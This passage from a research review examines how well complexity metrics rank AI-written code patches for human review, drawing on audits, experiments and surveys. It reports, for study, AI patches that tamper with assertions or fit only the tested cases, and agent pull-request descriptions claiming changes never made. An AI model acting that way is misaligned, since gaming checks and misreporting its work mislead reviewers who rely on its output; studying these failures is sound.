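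Failed solutions by GPT-4o and Llama tended to be more complex than their successful ones, while GPT-3.5's failed solutions tended to be simpler than its successful ones, perhaps because they left out necessary steps. Ranking complex solutions as more likely to be wrong, based on GPT-4o's code, would therefore have put many of GPT-3.5's solutions in the wrong order.

Even a strong relation here would concern only the chance that a solution has a defect. Nobody reviewed the solutions, so the experiment can't show which defects a reviewer would have missed. A complex solution could be more likely to fail and also more likely to make a reviewer suspicious.

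The tests also remove many errors before review starts, because teams usually run a project's tests automatically and an agent can fix or abandon a patch that fails them. The defects left for the reviewer are mostly in plausible patches, which pass the available tests whether or not they are correct. Sepidband and colleagues counted every solution that passed as a success, which would include the faulty refund patch.

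## Which errors in AI-written patches the metrics can register

Complexity metrics count features of code such as branches and nesting. An error may change none of these features, and some errors lower the score by leaving out code that would have raised it. How much this matters for a ranking depends on which errors AI models make and which of those remain when a reviewer opens the patch.

### The errors that models make

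*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 126 studies and now extends to June 2026. Functional bugs, which make code produce the wrong output or do the wrong job, appear in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs, such as crashes, poor error handling and slow code, appear in 59%, and syntax errors in 48%. These figures don't show how common each type of bug is, because a study counts once however many bugs of that type it found.

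The functional bugs include faulty logic, misuse of library functions, and code that does something other than what the user asked for. Missing checks mostly fall under stability. Models also call functions that don't exist, which Gao and colleagues treat as a cause of bugs rather than a separate type.

The survey covers older models writing short functions more than agents writing patches. GPT models appear in 85% of the studies, while Claude and Gemini models each appear in fewer than 10%. Only 13 studies examined GitHub Copilot, and three examined Cursor. The survey also excludes studies that focus on security, so it largely leaves out flaws like the command injections in Cotroneo's data.

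### The errors that tests leave behind

The tests that an agent's patch must pass before review catch some errors much more reliably than others. Any test that runs `overdue_total` on an overdue invoice will expose a syntax error or a call to a nonexistent function. If the agent forgot to exclude paid invoices, the test will expose the mistake only if one of its invoices is both overdue and paid. The errors that reach reviewers are therefore mostly in situations that the tests don't cover.

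Revising a patch to pass tests can also make a pass weaker evidence that the patch is correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an experiment with 449 tasks in which AI-generated tests checked patches by two models. Among the patches that passed, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed a second set of tests that the models hadn't seen. After the models revised their patches using the results of the first tests, the number that passed both sets rose slightly, from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But among patches that passed the first set, the share that failed the second also rose, to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o.

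Several teams have audited patches that passed their tests. Two used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch from an issue's description, and the patch must pass tests written by the project's developers. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue themselves. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the projects' tests on 877 passing patches from three agents and found that 68 (7.8%) were incorrect.

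Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests to find differences in behaviour between each agent's patch and the developers' own. The tests revealed differences in 260 patches (29.6%), but a patch can behave differently and still be correct. They inspected 77 of these patches, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, and 6 fixed only part of it.

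In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited 11,041 patches that had passed the existing tests. The patches came from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025, whose models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers used GPT-5 to write deliberately wrong patches that also passed those tests, and then to write new tests that rejected the wrong patches. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%).

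New tests can be too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, they demanded details of the developers' patch that the issue didn't require, such as a maximum length for a piece of output. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests, and leaving out all 53 tasks would still give 1,683 rejected patches. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand:

| Type of error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
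| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Unhandled boundary case, such as an empty input | 6 |
| Count or position off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between passing tests and being correct. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2) tried to fix 229 real bugs in LLVM, which many programming languages use to translate source code into machine instructions. Each bug came with hundreds of tests. GPT-5 did best, with passing patches for 118 bugs. An active LLVM maintainer reviewed every passing patch and judged only 46 of GPT-5's to be valid.

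Some of the invalid patches changed code in the wrong place. Others tampered with an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition the program relies on is false. Still others avoided the reported failure without fixing its cause, or worked only for the cases in the tests.

"Valid" is a stricter standard than "correct" here, because the maintainer also rejected patches whose only fault was that they would make compiled programs slower. The verdicts come from a single person. All the models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may leave fewer errors or a different mix. The audits measure how often passing patches are wrong, but not how many of the errors an ordinary reviewer would have missed.

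### What each error does to the score

Suppose an agent submits a patch that adds `overdue_total` to the shop's program. The table shows how different errors change the function's complexity scores and what a reviewer would need to know to notice each error.

| Version of `overdue_total` | Cognitive complexity | Cyclomatic complexity | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | – |
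| Wrong comparison: "due > today" | 7 | 5 | What "overdue" means |
| Missing check: no inner "if" | 3 | 3 | What "overdue" means |
| Half of a check missing: no "and not invoice.paid" | 6 | 4 | That the list includes paid invoices |
| Wrong function: converts amounts to dollars instead of euros | 7 | 5 | Which currency the shop uses for totals |
| Invented function: calls a conversion that doesn't exist | 7 | 5 | Which functions exist |
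| Misread requirement: ignores a 14-day grace period | 7 | 5 | That customers have a grace period |
| Symptom-level repair: skips invoices with no due date | 9 | 6 | Why the due date is missing |
| Conflict elsewhere: a later patch changes how `paid` works | 7 | 5 | That `overdue_total` uses `paid` |

(Function calls and arithmetic add no points, so a correct version with a currency conversion or a grace period would also score 7 and 5.)

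Without the inner "if", the function adds up every invoice the shop has sent, including paid ones and ones that aren't due yet. Its cognitive complexity falls from 7 to 3, so a ranking would list the defective patch as easier to review than the correct one. In a queue where most functions score between 2 and 8, that drop could move a patch from near the top to near the bottom. The same omission would hardly change the rank of a function that scores 40, but most ordinary functions score low, as Lavazza's data showed.

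Some omissions don't lower the score. One SWE-bench issue concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The correct patch converts the password to text because the next step requires it. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test used only a text password. The conversion is a function call, so leaving it out doesn't change the cognitive complexity.

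The audits disagree about how common omissions are. In the sample that Wang and colleagues inspected, only 4 of the 77 differences in behaviour came from the agent leaving out a change that the developers made, while 21 came from the agent changing something extra. This counts against the idea that agents mainly leave things out. However, the largest category, "divergent implementation" (36 cases), could include patches that made the right change but missed a special case within it. Only 22 of the 77 patches were clearly wrong, and 6 of those (27%) were partial fixes, which is close to the other audit's figure of 35% for incomplete fixes.

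A patch that treats a symptom rather than its cause can raise a function's cognitive complexity score. Suppose `overdue_total` crashes because a faulty import left some invoices without a due date. An agent could stop the crash by adding an "if" at the start of the loop that skips those invoices, but the total would then omit money that customers owe. The new "if" adds 2 points because it is inside the loop, which raises the score from 7 to 9. Repairing the import would leave the score at 7. So would adding the check to the existing condition with another "and", so the effect depends partly on coding style.

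A patch by the agent CodeStory for SymPy, a mathematics library, follows the same pattern. When a setting called "evaluate" was off, SymPy wrongly reported that ordinary points had imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch put the check for imaginary coordinates inside a new "if", which skipped it when the setting was off. This removed the false error, but SymPy then also accepted points that had imaginary coordinates. The extra "if" and the deeper nesting add at least 2 points to the cognitive complexity. The developers' correct patch adds none, because it only changed how the check tested each coordinate. A complexity ranking would therefore correctly put the defective patch above the correct one.

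A patch's score can't reflect a conflict with code that the patch doesn't touch. Suppose a later patch turns `paid` from a stored value into a function. Python treats a function that is mentioned but not called as true, so `not invoice.paid` is now always false and `overdue_total` always returns 0. The shop's tests may still pass if they use simplified stand-in invoices. The reviewer of the later patch may never see `overdue_total`, and no scoring method would include it unless it is in one of the changed files.

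Agents may be particularly prone to leaving related code unchanged. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), their patches tend to be small and local and rarely make broad changes in several places. In another SymPy issue, an agent updated part of a class but not the helper functions that also create its objects. The missing changes would mostly have replaced one name with another, which would barely have affected a complexity score.

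Other metrics respond to different errors. If the last line of the loop were "total = invoice.amount" instead of "total += invoice.amount", the function would return only the amount of the last overdue invoice. A test with a single invoice would pass. Cognitive complexity would stay at 7, but DepDegree, which counts the places each value could have come from, would fall from 9 to 7, so this error, too, would make the function look simpler.

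### Whether complex code hides the error

Cognitive complexity could still rank patches usefully even if every row of the table is correct, because it is supposed to measure how hard code is to follow, not to detect defects. Suppose reviewers miss a reversed comparison 20% of the time in `overdue_total` and 50% of the time in a function that scores 30. A complexity ranking would then work for this error, even though the error changes neither score. The metric's usefulness therefore depends on whether complex surrounding code makes a defect harder to see, which probably varies with the type of error.

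The argument for the metrics is strongest for logic errors. To notice a reversed comparison, a reviewer has to work out when the line runs and what the values mean at that point, and deep nesting makes both harder. Singh's experiment supports this, since people accepted incorrect revisions more often in complex code. Logic errors were also the largest group in the hand-checked SWE-bench patches.

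But some of those logic errors are in code that is easy to follow. One Django issue concerned a "Save as new" button, which should appear for users who have permission to add records. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a patch that also required permission to change records. The condition is easy to understand, but to find the defect, the reviewer has to know that only the add permission should be required. Simplifying the surrounding function wouldn't help with that.

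Missing checks may be either easier or harder to notice in simple code. A reviewer following nested branches has less attention left for cases the code doesn't handle, so a missing check might be more obvious in a short function, and the function's lower score would then be right. But short, tidy code also gives the reviewer less reason to look for a missing check. No experiment appears to have tested which effect is stronger.

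Some evidence suggests that missing checks are hard to notice even in simple code. In a survey summarized by Gao and colleagues, 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models to write code found most bugs easy to identify, but named omitted edge cases, misunderstandings and unconfirmed assumptions among the hard ones. In a study of Chromium OS, reviewers missed most of the known input-validation defects, though the study's search method probably exaggerates the share missed.

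A patch's description can make an omission even harder to notice. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined agents' descriptions that didn't match their code. The most common mismatch, at 45.4%, was a description of a change the agent hadn't made. A reviewer who reads "excludes paid invoices" in the description may not check whether the code does so.

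Complexity matters less when an agent calls the wrong function. To judge a call to `to_dollars`, a reviewer has to know which currency the shop uses, even in a function with a complexity score of 0. The same applies to less obvious cases, such as a library function that handles empty values differently from a similar one. Complex surrounding code could still use up the reviewer's time before they look up what the function does.

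The ranking may help reviewers catch a patch that fixes only the symptom of a bug, although the score doesn't measure whether the patch fixes the cause. For example, if a faulty import leaves some invoices without a due date, a patch might add an "if" that skips them. The new "if" raises the score, which may bring the patch to a specialist who knows about the import, but a legitimate new check would raise the score by the same amount. A reviewer who doesn't know about the import and spends longer on the patch will mainly confirm that it skips those invoices, which was already clear.

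### Knowledge that isn't in the code

A reviewer cannot identify some defects from the code alone, however simple the code is. Whether `due < today` should be `due <= today` depends on whether the shop counts an invoice as overdue on its due date. The grace period is a business rule that the programmer may have learned from an email. The information needed to spot the conflict over `paid` is elsewhere in the program, so a reviewer could at least search for it. A reviewer often needs no outside knowledge to spot a reversed comparison or a missing check that the function's name implies.

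Zietsman (2026) tested this distinction with AI reviewers and short Python functions that each contained a planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook errors, such as an off-by-one mistake, in every attempt. Results varied much more for functions that broke a rule from a specialist field. One function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 missed the swap in all five attempts, and each time Claude's review described the swapped values as the official rule. Gemini caught it every time. None of the four AI reviewers ever caught a violation of a medical coding rule.

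Swapping 45 and 30 in the fuel rule changes none of the complexity metrics. The experiments were small, though, and the bugs were chosen to test the idea. A reviewer who works in aviation would probably know the rule, but one who doesn't might do no better than Claude. The chance of missing a defect therefore depends on how well the reviewer's knowledge fits the patch.

Sometimes the agent doesn't have the necessary information either. Wu and colleagues report an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which 10% of the issue descriptions lacked information needed for the solution, such as an exact name or message. In a real project, the issue may also omit rules that the team takes for granted. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) cites bans on console output in service code and on certain kinds of parallel task in the storage layer. A single function call can break either rule without increasing the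 cognitive complexity score.

Even reviewers who have seen the correct patch can disagree about what counts as a fix. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had three members of their team at Google judge 52 AI-written patches that passed the relevant test. Each rater read the bug report and the correct patch, wrote a list of requirements, and judged the patches against it. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three new raters who shared carefully prepared requirements reached 0.66 on the same patches.

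The original raters disagreed mainly because they interpreted the cause of the bug differently, had different views on unnecessary changes, applied different standards for matters other than function, or misunderstood the code. A complexity metric is meant to predict only misunderstandings of the code. Shi and colleagues studied just five bugs, and disagreement isn't the same as missing a defect. But the improvement came from telling raters what a correct patch had to do, without changing the complexity of the code they read.

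## How reviewers read and judge code they know or think is AI-written

When a team fits a complexity ranking to its past reviews, the result depends on how hard the code was and also on how the reviewers spent their effort. Suppose that, in human-written patches, reviewers missed 20% of the defects in simple code and 40% in complex code. AI-written patches could be exactly as hard to follow and still produce different figures, if reviewers read more or less carefully when they know or suspect that a model wrote the code. The numbers below are hypothetical:

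| How reviewers read AI-written patches | Defects missed in simple patches | Defects missed in complex patches |
|---|---|---|
| As they read human-written ones | 20% | 40% |
| Less carefully, however the code looks | 30% | 50% |
| More carefully, however the code looks | 10% | 30% |
| Less carefully, but only when the code looks simple | 50% | 40% |

If reviewers become more or less careful with all AI-written patches, a complexity score still ranks those patches correctly. The ranking would go wrong only if a team put AI-written and human-written patches in one queue. But if reviewers relax only over code that looks simple, the ranking is backwards. The ranking therefore depends most on whether reviewers' care varies with how simple the code looks, but studies have mostly measured reviewers' overall trust in AI-written code.

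### How closely programmers look at the code

*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) reports some early measurements from 21 computer science students who worked on a Minesweeper game in Python. They spent 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, and 20 minutes with a human partner. With the partner, they typed for half the time and watched and commented for the other half. An eye tracker recorded usable data for 15 of the students, including fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

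| | With Copilot | Typing, with a human partner | Watching a human partner type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average Halstead difficulty | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Readability, rated by other programmers (0 to 4) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Fixations per token | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Reading time per token (milliseconds) | 585 | 696 | 664 |

The code was mostly comparable, and the only code metric that differed significantly was Halstead difficulty, which was higher with Copilot. Even so, students using Copilot spent 16% less time on each token than when they typed with a partner, and 12% less than when they watched a partner type. Watching is the better comparison for code review, because reviewers also read code they didn't write. Al Madi also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

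Misplaced trust could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the students had more code to read. They produced about 19 lines with Copilot, compared with 11 or 15 without it in the same amount of time. That leaves less time per token, even for someone who trusts Copilot no more than they would a partner. The students were also writing a program, which they could run and correct later, while a reviewer has to decide whether to approve somebody else's work. Al Madi didn't measure whether the students overlooked any defects.

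Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found that people examined code more closely when they knew that AI had written it. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code by Copilot, with 20 minutes to check and repair each one. They told half of the participants where the code came from. This group fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the others. They also spent longer looking at the material, averaging 254 seconds per program instead of 207, and reported more effort. They seemed to use search and navigation tools more often to follow the code, which ought to help with delocalized defects, but this difference wasn't significant at the 5% level.

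With only 14 people in each group, even the main differences were close to the threshold of statistical significance. The informed group may also have used Copilot more while making repairs, which could explain some of their success. Everyone knew they had something to repair, but an ordinary reviewer doesn't know whether a patch contains a defect, so knowing its source could have a larger or smaller effect in real reviews.

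Al Madi's students knew that they were using Copilot, so knowing the code's source can't explain why the two experiments' results differ in direction. The participants' roles probably matter more. Someone accepting suggestions while writing a program wants to get on with the work, but a person asked to repair a finished program is looking for faults. A reviewer's role is closer to repair, though a reviewer with thirty patches waiting also wants to get through them.

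Tang and colleagues didn't tell 14 of their participants that AI had written the code, and 11 of those 14 didn't realise it. Reviewers may therefore read an unlabelled AI-written patch as if a colleague had written it. If the label does make people look harder, they will miss more defects in unlabelled AI-written patches, which a complexity score can't distinguish from other patches.

### What the label changes

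Researchers can attach false labels to code to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed participants four real security flaws in open-source Java projects, each with two patches, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants chose the better patch and explained why. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the patches and a language model the other, and let them choose again. They obtained 93 valid responses, 79 from master's students and 14 from professionals.

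Participants switched to the other patch in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%) when the researchers attributed their chosen patch to a language model, compared with 12 of 186 cases (6.5%) when the researchers attributed it to a person. The odds of switching were about three times as high after the AI label. The 6.5% is a useful baseline because some people will change their minds whenever they get a second look.

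The effect came almost entirely from the students. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but the group is too small to show that they are unaffected by the label. At the students' rates, we would expect about five switches after the AI label and two after the human one, and a gap of three could easily disappear by chance.

Most participants appeared to give the label little weight. In 271 of the 372 explanations of their final choice, they didn't mention who had written the patches. In another 36, they said this hadn't affected their decision, and none of these participants had switched. But in 21 explanations, participants expressed more trust in human authors, sometimes without giving a technical reason.

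Iannone and colleagues had checked by hand that all eight patches fixed the flaw without otherwise changing what the program did. Participants therefore had no defect to miss, and the experiment measures only preference. A preference for human work could increase misses in a queue that mixes human and AI patches. If one patch in a pair had been defective and labeled as human-written, anyone who switched because of the label would have chosen the defective patch.

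Other label experiments have produced mixed results. Rahman and colleagues summarize one in which 37 students accepted patches slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. Singh found no significant effect of the label. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the researchers presented a patch as automated.

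If that shift also happens at work, it would weaken a complexity ranking. A reviewer who relies mainly on the tests may miss a defect they don't cover, however simple or complex the code is. AI-written patches have usually passed their tests before they reach a reviewer, so the reviewer learns very little by checking only whether they pass.

### What reviewers say they do

Practitioners say they are more suspicious of AI-written patches. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

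| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the patch if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
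| Works through difficult logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Rewrites part of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These answers conflict on how useful a complexity ranking would be. If reviewers insist on reasoning through the critical cases themselves, tangled code should hinder them more than it would if they could rely on a trusted colleague, and complexity might predict misses better for AI-written patches. But fewer respondents said that they work through difficult logic mentally, and more said that they run tests or rewrite the code. Deep nesting hinders reviewers less if they run the program and look at the result.

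This suspicion doesn't seem to make reviewers check more overall. Respondents named an average of 2.9 ways of checking difficult logic in AI-written patches and 3.0 in human-written ones. Among the activities that take up their time, they ranked reasoning about difficult logic equally high for both kinds of patch, but ranked running the code higher for AI-written ones.

All of this is self-reported. Someone who says they would block an uncertain patch is imagining that they have noticed the uncertain part, so a strict policy on uncertainty doesn't help with defects they miss. People may also describe how they think they ought to review rather than how they actually review when they are tired.

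### What reviewers do at work

Records from real reviews avoid that problem but are harder to interpret. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI-written patches became the norm, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed reviews and to have reviewed the extra patches more briefly.

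He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled patches with other patches by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company told its engineers to double their output using AI, the AI-labelled patches received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review. They didn't go through more rounds of review, so He and colleagues think reviewers were engaging more closely with the patches, not asking for extra rework. Part of the delay may instead be because the patches were harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

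These results are compatible. In any given month, reviewers may have given an AI-labelled patch slightly more attention than an unlabelled one of the same size. But the growing number of patches seems to have reduced the attention each one received, and by the end of the study about 90% carried the label. An AI-labelled patch in April 2026 could easily have received less scrutiny than a human-written one in early 2025. A team that fitted its ranking to the older reviews would then underestimate how much reviewers miss, and the order of the patches could also change if reviewers save time mainly on those that look simple.

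If reviewers were missing more defects in AI-labelled patches, developers should soon have had to repair them. He et al. therefore looked at what each developer did in the 14 days after merging an AI-labelled patch. The developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, with a difference of 0.6 percentage points. This is some evidence against a surge in missed defects that surfaced quickly. However, the researchers couldn't tell which fix repaired which patch, and they didn't count repairs by other people. The company may also have used the label more on safer changes.

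*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers wrote in 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of changed code. The conversations came from 300 open-source projects and ran from 2022 to November 2025. In 6,519 of them, a person reviewed code written by an AI agent.

| | People reviewing human-written code | People reviewing AI-written code |
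|---|---|---|
| Comments per conversation | 1.76 | About 1.97 (11.8% more) |
| Conversations that open with a question or remark aimed at understanding the code | 31% | 17% |
| Conversations that open with a suggestion alone, without a question or a criticism | 11.7% | 32.6% |
| Conversations that ended in a related code change without any exchange with an AI agent | 47.6% | 17.5% |

The longer conversations don't necessarily mean that reviewers read the code more closely, because agents reply to comments and some of the exchanges are about the agent rather than the code. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request and then said that it couldn't create one. The low rate of related changes is also ambiguous. About two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued with a reply from the agent, and the 17.5% figure leaves out any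 changes that followed those replies. Zhong and colleagues also counted a change only if the project merged the pull request, so rejected pull requests lower the figure even if the reviewer was right.

Reviewers ask fewer questions about AI-written code, perhaps because it is clearer or comes with a fuller description, or perhaps because they see little point in asking an agent why it wrote the code that way. Similarly, in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 70.9% of respondents said they request clarification when they check difficult logic in human-written patches, but only 50.0% said they do so for AI-written ones.

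Questions can expose defects that are hard to see in the code. If a colleague had written the refund patch, a reviewer might have asked why "not order.refunded" was gone, and the colleague might have remembered what it was for. With an agent's patch, the reviewer may just tell the agent what to change, or ask nobody. If fewer questions lead to more missed omissions, reviewers would miss more of them in simple patches as well as complex ones, and complexity would account for a smaller share of the misses. The conversations aren't enough to test this, because reviewers usually don't comment on defects they overlook.

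### Whether fluent code lowers a reader's guard

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues, without new data, that reviewers are likely to approve faulty AI-written code because it looks right. A programmer who changes an unfamiliar system without AI has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. Spinellis calls this requirement a built-in control gate. An AI-written patch can pass its automated checks without anyone understanding it, and the reviewer can then approve it, wrongly believing that they understand it.

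Spinellis gives two psychological reasons for this mistake. People with little skill at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it, because judging the result takes the same skill (the Dunning-Kruger effect). People also think they understand how things work better than they do. Researchers first demonstrated this "illusion of explanatory depth" by asking students to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

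In Spinellis's account, people make mistakes because they forget something, become overloaded or misread a specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, so even its faulty code tends to look plausible. Finally, Spinellis points to automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much and check less themselves. It leads to errors of commission, such as accepting a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, such as missing something the system left out.

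The control gate is a real difference, but it applies more to the author than to the reviewer. Reviewers of human-written code could always overestimate how well they understood it, as some of Scalabrino's participants did, but they were checking the work of someone who had needed to understand the system. With an AI-written patch, the reviewer may be the first person who tries to.

The claim about plausible errors is less certain. Some participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues found Copilot's mistakes easier to spot than their own, because Copilot approached the problem differently and the participants weren't prone to the same mistakes. One bug gave a lion feathers, which participants called ridiculous. Errors like that are less of a worry in patches that have passed a good set of tests. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, however, reviewers of real patches described the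 problem much as Spinellis does. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written patches are harder to approve, 46 mentioned code that looks convincing but is wrong, and 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project. Their answers can only reflect the convincing errors that somebody eventually caught.

Fluent code doesn't always score low on complexity, so even if Spinellis is right, low scores need not go with more misses. Suppose two versions of `overdue_total` both forget to exclude paid invoices. One has clear names and the comment "Add up unpaid invoices", and the other uses names such as `x` and `tmp`. Both have a cognitive complexity of 6. If reviewers trust the tidy version more, they will miss the defect more often there, a difference the score can't predict. Kraishan's data suggest that AI-written patches do vary in this way, since agents differed much more in how they used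 comments than in how deeply they nested their code. Fluency would then make a complexity ranking less accurate, but it wouldn't reverse the order.

The order would reverse only if reviewers relaxed because the code's structure was simple. Another eye-tracking experiment, summarised in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, gives this some support. People's fixations were shorter when the code avoided nesting, while the total time they spent didn't depend on whether its logic was correct. But shorter fixations may just mean that the code was easier to take in, not that people read it less carefully.

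The explanations Iannone and colleagues collected contain evidence for both sides. When asked what had influenced their decisions, 86% of participants rated readability highly, but only 43% rated the number of changed lines highly. Professionals mentioned how easy a patch was to understand in 43% of their explanations and its security in 27%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because they knew the patches had passed tests. That assumption would be risky with real AI-written patches, many of which pass their tests but are still wrong.

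On the other hand, participants as a whole mentioned security more often than ease of understanding (45% of explanations against 36%), and a few described choosing between these qualities. One found the second patch easier to follow but preferred the first, because the second failed to check file names. Participants could spot a missing check by comparing the two patches, which a reviewer given a single tidy patch cannot do.

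Singh's experiment is still the most direct evidence against a reversal. People accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, and the AI label did not significantly change that effect. If people relaxed over simple code because they thought AI had written it, the label should have weakened the effect of complexity. But participants had to judge one particular revision, which probably kept them alert even when the code was simple. Reviewers seem more likely to relax in the middle of a long queue, when nothing marks a patch as needing closer attention.

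Reviewers' habits may also change as they see more AI-written code. A developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) says that reviewing AI-written pull requests develops "a critical eye for subtle bugs". The study's theory also includes the possibility that a high volume of AI-written code could make reviews shallower, leaving reviewers with less practice and making them worse at reviewing later patches. Reviewers who learn where a model tends to go wrong might start looking for missing checks in its simplest functions, while those who lose practice might stop following nested code and approve it anyway. The chance of a missed defect at a given complexity score would then change over time, even if the model's code didn't.

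## Other signals that could direct reviewers' attention

A complexity score is worth using only if it adds information to the signals a team already has, such as patch size, file order, the bug history of the changed code and an AI reviewer's verdict. Some of these signals relate to the probability that a patch has a defect, some to the probability that a reviewer misses it, and some to both.

### Size and spread

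Patch size probably affects both how likely a patch is to contain a defect and how likely a reviewer is to miss it. At Mozilla, larger patches were more likely to introduce bugs. In the jEdit experiment, reviewers missed a larger share of the defects in larger patches. In Chromium OS, whether reviewers caught a security defect seemed to depend more on the number of directories the patch touched than on its complexity. Counting lines, files and directories is also easier than measuring complexity.

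If size or clutter makes reviewers miss defects, splitting a patch might help. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 professionals and students a patch of about 100 lines to a small Java game. The patch gave one enemy a new behaviour and reorganised a method that all the enemies share. The researchers planted three defects in the patch. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received each change in its own pull request.

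Participants with the combined patch found 20 of a possible 42 defects, and those with the split patches found 17. Chance could easily explain the difference. By a rough calculation from the spread of the results, the effect of splitting could be anywhere from 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more defects found per person, out of three. Splitting reduced false alarms from six to one, and review times were similar.

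Both groups had the same amount of code to read, so the experiment separates the effect of mixing two changes from the effect of length. The result still matters for a ranking, because splitting a patch lowers the size and total complexity of each part. Both parts could then rank lower, even though reviewers are no more likely to catch the defects in them.

### The position of a file in the review

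Review tools usually list a patch's files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. A file's position can affect whether a reviewer notices a defect in it, even though it doesn't cause the defect. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested this with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a Java patch with five short files, without knowing that two contained planted defects.

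One defect was a boundary error. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a discount, but the condition tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 did not get it. The other defect was a missing "break" in a "switch", which made the program charge twice the correct shipping cost to the UK. For one group, the file with the boundary error came first and the file with the missing "break" came last. The other group saw the files with these two swapped.

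| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The miss probability for the boundary error rose from 39% to 64% even though the code, and therefore its complexity score, stayed the same. The difference for the missing "break" wasn't statistically significant. The gap between the two effects could be due to chance, so these results don't show that position matters only for some defects. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Even so, almost three-quarters of them thought position hadn't influenced whether they found each defect.

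A much larger study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), found that this effect was very small in real projects. The researchers examined 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects. They counted a review as having missed a bug in a file if the next pull request that changed the file included a bug fix to it. This happened for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. Their figures imply an AUC of about 0.51 for predicting these fixes from a file's position, which is barely better than chance.

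This doesn't contradict the experiment, because a later bug fix depends on the chance that the file had a defect as well as the chance that the reviewer missed it, and someone must have found the defect by the next change. The fix may also repair something older than the patch. The percentages are high because they cover only files that developers changed again, so they aren't the share of all reviewed files that contained a bug. A file's position also depends on the size of the patch, since only a patch with at least thirty files has a thirtieth file.

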